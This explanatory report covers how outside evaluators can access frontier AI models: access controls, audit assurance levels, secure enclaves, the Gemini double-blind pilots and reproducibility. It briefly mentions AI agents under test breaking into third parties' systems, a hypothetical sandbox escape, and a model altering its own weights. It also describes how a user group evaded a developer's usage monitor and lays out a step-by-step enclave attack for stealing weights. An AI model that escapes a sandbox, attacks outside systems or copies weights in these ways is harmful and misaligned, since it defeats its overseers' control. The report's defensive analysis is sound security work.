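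Expiring credentials limit how long an outside party keeps access. A login that stops working on a set date is safer than one that somebody has to remember to close, but it can still be misused before that date. The expiry date also may not cover the credentials that programs hold. Many services give a program a short-lived token, which works like a temporary password, and a refresh token, which the program uses to get a new one when the first expires. In the chatbot case in RUSI's list, the attackers stole refresh tokens too. If a developer cancels only the short-lived token, a thief who has the refresh token can use it to regain access.

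Developers should also require hardware keys, small devices that a person plugs in when logging in. These stop a stranger with a stolen password, but not an employee who logs in and then lets friends use the session.

Logs let a developer reconstruct what happened, and reviewing them may expose distillation or other unusual use. Reviewing them fails when misuse looks ordinary. According to Tom's Hardware, the Mythos group stuck to simple tasks such as building websites to avoid Anthropic's notice. A monitor that looked for hacking requests would have found none in two weeks of use. Checking where each account's connections came from might have worked better if several people were using one login from different places.

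### Controls on the place and the tools

In a supervised room, evaluators work on the developer's premises at terminals that cannot connect to the internet or accept an external drive. This protects large files very well. If an evaluator secretly photographed a screen once a second and captured 5,000 bytes of the weights in each picture, copying two terabytes would take nearly 13 years without a break, or more than nine months after 16-fold compression.

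A supervised room protects small secrets much less than large ones. Someone can memorize or write down a description of the architecture, the outline of a training method, or a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Supervisors can also be bribed or distracted, and a terminal with a working port can be attacked with tools such as the $180 cable that RAND described. Evaluators lose time to travel and often cannot use their own software.

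A restricted fine-tuning service lets evaluators change a model without running their own code next to the weights. An ordinary training script runs on the machine that holds the weights, so a few extra lines could save a copy or hide pieces of it in the results. With a restricted service, the evaluator uploads only data and settings, and the developer's program does the training. The service can still offer some choice of objective. For example, it could minimise

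L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σᵢ log p_θ(rᵢ | xᵢ)

The first part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the second sum penalises typical refusals rᵢ that the evaluator supplies. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. The service would also have to limit how far the second sum can fall, or training could keep lowering it while making everything else worse.

This greatly reduces the risk of theft, though a flaw in the program that reads the uploaded files could still let an attacker run code. Evaluators can use only the methods the service's designers foresaw, so they don't get the free choice of objective that AL3, the deepest access level, includes. It also leaves a model that doesn't refuse requests on the developer's servers. Anyone who steals the evaluator's login can use that model until the developer deletes it.

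Contracts can require evaluators to delete everything they took away, including transcripts, working attacks and the weights. This reduces the risk from forgotten copies and lets the developer sue an evaluator who doesn't comply. But the developer cannot verify that every copy is gone, because a file may survive in a backup or on a laptop. The contract also does not bind anyone who steals the files, and damages from a small evaluator would not make up for the loss of a frontier model.

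Different kinds of outside work call for different combinations:

| Work | Access | Most useful controls | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with prompts | Outputs of one model | Accounts tied to that model, expiry dates, limits on volume | Distillation, and leaked attack prompts |
| Reading activations | Internals, read-only | Supervised room, or analysis on the server with small results | Evaluators remember or note down design secrets |
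| Fine-tuning | Changes to a disposable copy | Restricted service, no downloads, quick deletion | Misuse of a model without refusals |
| Reviewing training records and test results | Documents | Supervised reading, a small vetted team | Disclosure of methods or known weaknesses |

Testing prompts on a model that is already sold to the public requires few access controls, because evaluators can do only what ordinary customers can. Testing an unreleased model, or one with its filters off, justifies the full set of controls.

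### What evaluators object to

Controls that protect the developer's secrets can expose the evaluator's. A developer that logs an evaluator's prompts gets a copy of the test and can learn what the evaluator looks for. A fine-tuning service receives the evaluator's training data, and a supervisor in the room can watch how the evaluator works.

Controls also take time away from short projects. Waiting three days for background checks and approvals would use up almost a third of the ten working days in a two-week evaluation. A further delay for each new request would discourage evaluators from following up anything unexpected.

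Vetting lets a developer choose its critics, and this is the objection hardest to answer with better engineering. A developer can reject a group because of a harsh earlier report but cite weak security, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A non-compete clause, one of the contractual controls RUSI lists, could make this worse if it kept a small evaluator from working with other developers.

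Developers can fairly reply that somebody has to be able to refuse access on security grounds, since the Mythos group got in through an evaluator's employee. The disagreement is about who should decide and whether anyone can check the reasons. It would narrow if developers had to apply published security requirements and explain each refusal to an independent body.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify, and propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend that all frontier developers start there. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3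 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

These assurance levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. An auditor with full access to a model's internals could still offer only low assurance if they had to take the company's word about which model they were testing. A published assurance level would show readers when a developer had kept an audit shallow, though it would not force the developer to be more open.

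To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could take over much of the vetting from developers. Under the White House accord, each company currently picks its own auditor. The new body would not stop a company from picking the most lenient accredited firm, so Brundage and colleagues also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

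Researchers who work without a developer's invitation risk a ban or a lawsuit when they report a flaw, because testing a model's safeguards often breaks the terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, not to punish research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to people who follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving victims with no one to hold responsible. The second condition matters because, in the incidents of July 2026, agents under test broke into third parties' systems. A safe harbour does not give researchers access to an unreleased model.

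None of these remedies keeps test questions secret from a developer that runs the model. The developer can promise to log only times, accounts and volumes, or to store the text so that its staff can open it only after an alarm. The evaluator has to trust that promise unless the work runs in a secure enclave.

### An example: two weeks of fine-tuning

Suppose an auditor asks to fine-tune an unreleased model for two weeks to find out whether its refusals hide dangerous knowledge of biology. The model's weights take up two terabytes.

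The auditor needs to change the model and read its answers, but does not need to hold the weights. The developer should therefore offer a restricted service for fine-tuning a disposable copy of the model, kept apart from the servers that customers use. The service should accept harmful training examples but not let the auditor download the altered weights.

Three vetted people get access, each with a hardware key and an account that works for this project only. The accounts, and any tokens attached to them, expire after 14 days. The developer sets a limit on outputs based on the test plan:

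5,000 questions × 10 answers each × 400 tokens = 20 million tokens

At about four bytes per token, that is 80 megabytes of text, or 0.004% of the size of the weights, so even an intruder who hid weights in the answers could extract almost none of them.

During the audit, the developer logs traffic volumes and connection details, and keeps the text of the exchanges sealed unless an alarm is triggered. On the last day of the audit, it deletes the altered models and the auditor's training data. The auditor stores any dangerous answers on a computer with no network connection and deletes them once the findings are final. The contract gives the developer a week to correct errors and ask for hazardous details to be removed, but no veto over publication. It also includes a safe harbour, which protects the auditor from penalties for running the agreed tests.

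The biggest remaining security risk is misuse of the altered model. If each of the three people had a 0.5% chance (a guess) of misusing their access or losing control of it during the two weeks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1.5%. The damage would be limited to what somebody could learn from 20 million tokens, which might still include dangerous instructions or enough material to imitate the model on a narrow subject. The weights would be about as safe as they were on the developer's servers before the audit.

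The audit may also miss something. Ten working days is half of what the EU's code counts as appropriate for most evaluations, and the auditor cannot use its own training methods on the service. If fine-tuning does not raise the model's score, the auditor can report only that this training data, in this much time, did not bring out a hidden ability.

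## Can outsiders run a model without being able to read its weights?

The auditor in the two-week example never holds the weights, but it has to trust the developer not to read its questions or training data. A secure enclave, a processor feature that keeps data encrypted in memory, could remove much of the need for that trust. It could also let a customer run a developer's weights on the customer's machine without being able to read them. This second use is much harder to secure because the customer can open the machine and attach equipment to the memory.

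### How an enclave works

Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt the file to use it. Anyone who controls the machine can then read the contents from memory. An enclave keeps the data hidden from the machine's operator even while the processor works on it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism, starting with the chip. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

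Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who inspects the memory or the disk finds only encrypted data.

Encryption alone is not enough, because a program inside the enclave could simply send the data out. Users therefore need to know exactly which software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The layers include the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the container software and the application. In simplified form, the record grows like this:

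mᵢ = hash(mᵢ₋₁, layerᵢ)

A change to any layer changes the final value, m. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of which software the enclave is running:

s = sign(chip's private key, (m, r, K))

Here, r is a random number that the user has just sent, which stops the operator from reusing an old attestation. K is a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares m with the value they expect. If everything matches, the user sends their data, encrypted so that only the enclave that created K can read it.

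The user needs a reproducible build to know what value of m to expect. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. The user can then compute m or ask somebody they trust to do it. Without a reproducible build, the user can tell that the software is some fixed program, but not which one.

The software also has to be safe to run. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip has signed the attestation. Software for enclaves therefore disables remote logins, the keyboard and the screen, and restricts outgoing messages.

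### Who the user still has to trust

An enclave lets the user rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's operator. The user has to trust the manufacturer to keep its certification keys safe and to be honest about the chip's lowest layers of software, which are closed-source. Trask and colleagues argue that a manufacturer could not easily use those layers against one victim, because every user of the chip gets the same ones. The user also has to trust the operator and the manufacturer not to collude.

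A mistake in any layer can undo the protection. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a mistake in the company's enclave technology for virtual machines. On some recent chips, an administrator could change how the processor routes certain memory traffic and potentially tamper with a protected virtual machine. AMD has released or scheduled fixes. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research on Intel's counterpart, TDX, in which the host computer traced which parts of memory a protected virtual machine was using. These patterns can indirectly reveal some of the machine's data.

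*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's enclaves encrypt data on its way to the GPU but leave it unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where access rules protect it. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Anyone who can get past the access rules or probe the memory directly can therefore read a running model's weights. Probing is difficult because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor.

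### Hiding the weights and the questions at once

Developers and evaluators both have secrets, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives a formal definition of the conflict. Let P_M be the information that the model's developer wants to hide and P_E the information that the evaluator wants to hide. R_M and R_E are what each of them needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

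P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator may need access to a model's internals, and the developer's service has to receive the evaluator's questions to answer them. Evaluators hide their questions mainly to keep them out of training data, but also because some questions about hacking or weapons are dangerous in themselves. According to the same paper, OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, rather than the fully private one because of concern about exposing questions.

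Trask and colleagues propose a procedure called double-blind evaluation, in which both sides put their secrets into one enclave:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a machine with a GPU. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
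4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real files and code over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The review in step 6 could expose any trade secrets in the code, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. This is possible because even a secret architecture consists of small, publicly known operations.

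Hiding the questions from the developer prevents it from noticing misuse. If the model in the enclave doesn't refuse harmful requests, a dishonest evaluator could ask it for dangerous instructions. The developer can reduce this risk by approving only code that returns scores instead of full answers, but then the evaluator can't read the answers to check the scoring.

### The pilots with Gemini

On August 27, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a closed commercial model. The evaluation ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model, on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel's TDX encrypted the machine's main memory. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that managed the uploads and approvals.

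OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two pilots. The first used questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. In the second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

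OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a much smaller trial that came before these pilots, in 2024. OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five questions from a public biology dataset. Neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed, so the trial tested only the software. The Gemini pilots also tested whether organisations would trust it with real secrets.

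Trask and colleagues say the enclave uses less than 5% extra computing power, but they take that figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, and not from measurements in the pilots. Jain and colleagues, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, put the added delay at about 10–20%. At 20%, a ten-hour test would take 12 hours, which few auditors would mind. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles.

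### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilots did not fully follow the procedure. Gemini's inference software contains proprietary functions, and rewriting it with public ones would have been too much work for the project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the enclave couldn't check all the hidden parts against the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

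Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same file, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. The source code is public, and outsiders have validated the build process, but AVERI had to accept Google's published value for m instead of computing it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

Google thus owned the model, the inference software and the machine, and it checked the proof that the machine was behaving properly. An enclave normally protects a user unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. In the pilots, the cloud provider was also the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its questions. The arrangement still gave AVERI more protection than an ordinary online service, and Google's control doesn't imply that it looked at the questions. Running the pilots on a third company's cloud, with an independent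 attestation service, would be a stronger test.

*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half from Google and the rest from OpenMined and the organisations that supplied or ran the evaluations. They are open about the limits, which makes the account more credible, but nobody independent of the project has assessed it. The pilots provide little evidence about protecting weights on somebody else's machine, because Gemini's weights never left Google's cloud.

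Enclaves are also harder to use for large models, which must be split across many GPUs. An 80-gigabyte GPU can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such GPUs for its weights alone, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. According to Jain and colleagues, one enclave can cover at most a single rack of NVIDIA GPUs and does not protect traffic between racks.

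Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain models that are good at hacking. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic, because the enclave computes the hashes as it loads the software. A change the model made later, in memory, would go unnoticed unless another program kept measuring.

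### Three attacks on enclave memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat enclaves by attaching a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the first, WireTap, which attacks SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the second, Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the third, in which the WireTap researchers extended their method to newer hardware.

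| Attack | Cost of the device | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | A server with older DDR4 memory | The key that signs Intel SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | A server's motherboard, with DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | A server with current DDR5 memory, and control of its operating-system kernel | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |

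WireTap took at most 45 minutes to extract the key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the device and prepare the software.

The Battering RAM attack manipulates the electrical signals between the processor and memory to redirect the processor to memory locations it should not be able to reach. Intel confirms that this lets an attacker read and write memory inside an SGX enclave. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

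WireTap and TEE.fail only listen to the traffic. They work because the processor's encryption is deterministic:

scrambled value = encrypt(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always has the same encrypted value, so an eavesdropper who can't decrypt it can still recognise it when it appears again. When a processor signs an attestation, it uses its secret key a few bits at a time to look up entries in a small table. An attacker who has recorded what each encrypted entry looks like can see which one the processor fetches and so learn those bits. If the processor uses four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by watching a single signature.

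They then used the stolen key to sign false attestations for machines with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which made GPU programs running outside an enclave appear to be inside one.

Software updates can't fix this because the deterministic encryption is built into the processor. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise that limit to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

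The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel keeps such physical attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD had given the researchers behind Battering RAM the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel offers an optional mode on its newer server processors that gives some extra protection against Battering RAM, and it advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

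That reply is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an attacker has to get past the staff or recruit one of them. But Chuang and colleagues found that many services use enclaves because their users do not want to trust the operator. One of the systems they broke was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where a dishonest operator could have used the attack to profit undetected from other people's trades.

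### When the recipient owns the machine

Developers want to use enclaves in the same way, to put closed models on customers' premises. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that enclaves let developers run models on hardware they do not own while keeping control of the weights. The developer sends an encrypted weight file and releases the decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation.

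A recipient who wanted the weights could defeat this with the TEE.fail method:

1. The recipient attaches an interposer to one of its own servers and extracts the attestation key.
2. It starts an ordinary program on an unprotected machine and uses the stolen key to sign an attestation for the developer's approved software.
3. The developer's system checks the signature, finds it valid, and sends the decryption key.
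4. The program decrypts the weights and saves a copy.

The developer would see nothing unusual. An intruder in a data centre has to reach the server and take over its kernel, but the server's owner can already do both and has as much time as they like. The equipment costs a tiny fraction of what the developer spent training the model.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from chips in places known to be secure. This works well when an auditor and a developer use a third company's cloud, but it doesn't help when the chips have to be in the recipient's own building. A developer could instead supply a sealed machine and inspect it regularly, but by the time the developer finds a broken seal, someone may already have copied the weights.

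An enclave on a customer's premises is still worth having, because most leaks don't involve physically tampering with hardware. For example, the customer's employee who posted Mistral's model could not have done so if staff had been able to run the model but not read its weights. An enclave would also hinder a remote hacker who had taken over the host but had no physical access to its memory. The developer still needs to trust the institution, so it should not send weights to a customer it would refuse without an enclave.

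### Altering the weights so that they run but stay hidden

Some researchers have tried to do without special hardware. Cryptographers can already run a model on encrypted data with a mathematical guarantee that neither side learns the other's secrets. But Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and computing than ordinary inference, too much for real-time use of large language models.

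A cheaper idea is to publish altered weights that give the same answers but do not reveal the originals. The 2024 scheme TaylorMLP does this for one type of layer. For a single weight W, the layer's calculation is

y = W × Act(z + b)

where z is the input, b is another learned number and Act is a fixed, publicly known function. TaylorMLP approximates this curve with a polynomial around a typical input z₀, and publishes only the polynomial's coefficients:

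Θₙ = W × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) ÷ n!

Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of Act. The user can calculate y from the coefficients without seeing W or b. The polynomial takes up to eight times as long to run, a slowdown the designers intended to deter large-scale misuse. They also claimed that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the altered model.

Yang and colleagues broke the scheme with algebra. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels W:

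Θ₁ ÷ 2Θ₂ = Act′(z₀ + b) ÷ Act″(z₀ + b)

Everything on the left is public, and the only unknown on the right is z₀ + b. An ordinary numerical method can find it, and dividing Θ₁ by Act′(z₀ + b) then gives W.

In tests on six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

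This shows that an informal argument is weak evidence that a scheme will keep weights secret, though it does not prove that every such scheme will fail. A failure is also permanent, as with any public download. Yang and colleagues want designers to define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, prove that doing it is as hard as a well-studied mathematical problem, and then invite attacks before anyone relies on the scheme. Even if a scheme hid the weights perfectly, the holder could still distill the model, and the developer could not limit the number of questions.

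### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues address a different threat, in which a developer controls the software on a rented server but an attacker may spy from a neighbouring machine or tap the connection to the GPU. The attacker sees raw memory without the records that explain how it is organised. An attacker can usually manage without those records, because standard software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks.

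CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers and scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. It can also fill the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. In a test of the ordinary layout, the researchers reassembled 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be in any of

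32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

orders. The shuffling had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when it happened only occasionally.

The test assumes the attacker tries one order after another. But the weights within each page remain readable, and a page holds about a million 16-bit weights. A cleverer attacker might use statistical patterns to work out which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may find a way around the method, and say it is meant to make theft harder.

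CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system is trustworthy. A recipient who owns the server can read the map that links the scattered pages to the model's layers, so the method gives a developer almost no protection against that recipient.

### Hardware built for the purpose

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. Ordinary enclaves run on general-purpose processors with dozens of software components, and a flaw in any component could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system. Its hardware would accept only a short list of commands, keep the weights in a separate memory that the device writes once, and erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

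Such a device does not exist yet, but if it worked, it would be the best protection against a recipient who owns the machine, because its design would account for physical attack. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance strong enough to stop major states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. Nobody has yet worked out how to keep the module's answers from revealing too much, and a customer could still use them for distillation.

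### Which white-box analyses remain possible

The Gemini pilots used only prompts and answers. In principle, an enclave can also run the analyses that make white-box access valuable, because the evaluator's code runs next to the weights. The alternatives differ in how much they allow:

| Analysis | Secure enclave | TaylorMLP's altered weights | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes, but up to eight times slower | Yes |
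| Token probabilities | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only for the most likely tokens |
| Gradient search | With the developer's approval | Yes, in principle | Only if the designers include it |
| Probing and steering | With the developer's approval | Yes, in principle | Only if the designers include it |
| Fine-tuning | With the developer's approval, on a temporary copy | Not feasible, according to its designers, until the attack recovered the weights | No, because the stored weights cannot change |

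CloakLM is not in the table because it does not restrict the people who run the model. They can do every analysis and also copy the weights.

In an enclave, the developer must ensure that the evaluator's results do not contain the weights. A list of permitted functions blocks direct transmission, but hidden code could still write pieces of the weights into a results file. Capping the file's size limits how much each run can leak. With a one-megabyte cap, copying two terabytes of weights would take two million runs, or 125,000 if the weights were compressed 16-fold. The cap would hardly affect an evaluator who trains a probe inside the enclave and takes out only the probe's accuracy, but it would rule out taking out large sets of raw activations.

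When a model's weights are altered to hide the originals, white-box access makes the originals harder to keep secret. Someone who runs TaylorMLP's version on their own machine can read the values that enter and leave each layer. With enough of these values, they could try to solve for the original weights, as could someone who gets raw activations from an online service. Preventing this would require hiding the activations too, and evaluators would then lose much of what they wanted the weights for.

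The designers of a secure weight module face the same choice before they build it. To limit leaks, Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise to the outputs and withholding the model's written reasoning, all of which would make an evaluation less informative. The hardware would enforce the list of allowed commands, so evaluators who want gradients or activations would have to get commands for them included in the design before production starts.

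## What does reproducibility require, and how much of it survives restricted access?

An evaluator who tests a model inside an enclave or through a restricted service can publish the result, but readers usually can't repeat the test. How much this matters depends on what they want to check, because people use "reproducible" for three different aims.

Rerunning a test means running the same model with the same prompts and settings to see whether it produces the same output. Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with one's own methods, such as new questions on the same subject. An identity check confirms that the tested system is the one customers are using.

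| What it takes | Rerunning | Replicating | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Needed by whoever does the run | Needed only for findings about internals or fine-tuning, and a service can sometimes stand in | A fingerprint (hash) is enough |
| Code and settings | The exact originals | A clear account of what the test measured | Fingerprints of the filters and system prompt |
| Test data | The exact originals | New questions, ideally | None |
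| Container | Saves a lot of work | Optional | Optional |
| Stable service | Enough for an approximate rerun | Enough for tests that use only prompts | Not enough without proof of what is running |

### What a container fixes

A container image can fix the software versions and also hold the settings, prompts and scoring program. Small choices in these can change a score. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic cautions that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answer options. It recommends that evaluators document their configurations so others can reproduce the results.

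A container also preserves mistakes. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular program for running benchmarks. On a set of maths problems, the program gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. The developers have fixed the bug, but some maths scores from before August 23, 2025 may be wrong. Anyone who reran a test from an old container would have got the same wrong score, while someone who wrote their own scoring program might have noticed the problem.

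The image does not include the GPU or its driver, and different GPUs can produce slightly different numbers. If the model runs on the developer's service, the image does not include it either, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that the developer can change the model without notice.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

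Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which researchers sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City".

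The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server can give different answers to the same prompt because it processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Many engineers blamed the parallel design of GPUs, in which thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines ruled this out by showing that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

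The researchers rewrote the affected operations to add numbers in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. vLLM's documentation now describes a setting that makes outputs independent of the batch. Results can still differ between GPU models and software versions, so an exact rerun may require the same hardware as well as the same container.

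These differences usually matter little for an average over thousands of questions. They matter more for agents, because one changed word early in a long run can lead to a different action, and every later step starts from a different situation. If an agent escapes from a sandbox once, researchers may never reproduce the escape, even with the same weights and prompt, so they need the original transcript.

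### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* published the paper describing it in May 2024 without the code or weights, so researchers could use the model only through a website.

Structural biologists protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues. One signatory had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for *Nature* and never received the code, despite repeated requests. The AlphaFold3 website allowed ten predictions a day, so a test with 1,000 predictions would have taken 100 days. It also did not accept new drug-like molecules, which made one of the paper's central claims impossible to test. *Nature* had published pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols, but the signatories estimated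 that turning it into working software would take months.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts restrictions on code after weighing factors such as biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). Commercial interests also played a part, as DeepMind wanted to protect Isomorphic Labs' work on drug design, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*.

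The letter had more than 500 signatures when the developers promised to release the model to academics within six months. The trade magazine GEN later counted more than 1,000. An update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* confirms that the code and weights came out on November 11, 2024. Academics could then run as many predictions as their computers allowed, on molecules of their choice, and check the paper's claims directly.

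Some restrictions remained. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, notes that the licence covered only non-commercial use and that applicants for the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Drug companies, which have strong reasons to check such a model, could not use it in their work. The released code only ran the model, so academics still couldn't retrain it from scratch to check how its performance depended on the training data.

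Other groups had meanwhile begun building their own versions. The bioinformatics site CBIRT lists efforts by Baidu, ByteDance and Chai Discovery, among others. A successful rebuild is good evidence that the method works, but researchers needed the original model to confirm the accuracy that the paper reported for AlphaFold 3.

Access on request restored most of what academic reviewers had asked for, though only after publication. It is a poor precedent for a frontier language model, because a two-day check of an application form would do little to stop a leak, and the leaked weights of a general-purpose model could do more harm.

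### Published code and the system in use

A company can publish a great deal without showing the system it actually runs. PPC Land (2026) reports that the social network X released code for the recommendation engine behind its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, and that Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that the release apparently lacked the weightings that decide which posts get priority. X was also probably using a specialised model instead of the Grok model it had published. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency.

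Publishing the engine's actual weights would fill some of these gaps but create a risk of fraud. Scammers could run the engine on their own computers and adjust a post until it scored well, without X noticing the attempts. Outsiders would still not know whether the published files matched the system on X's servers. The same problem arises when a language model developer publishes weights and also sells a service under the same name.

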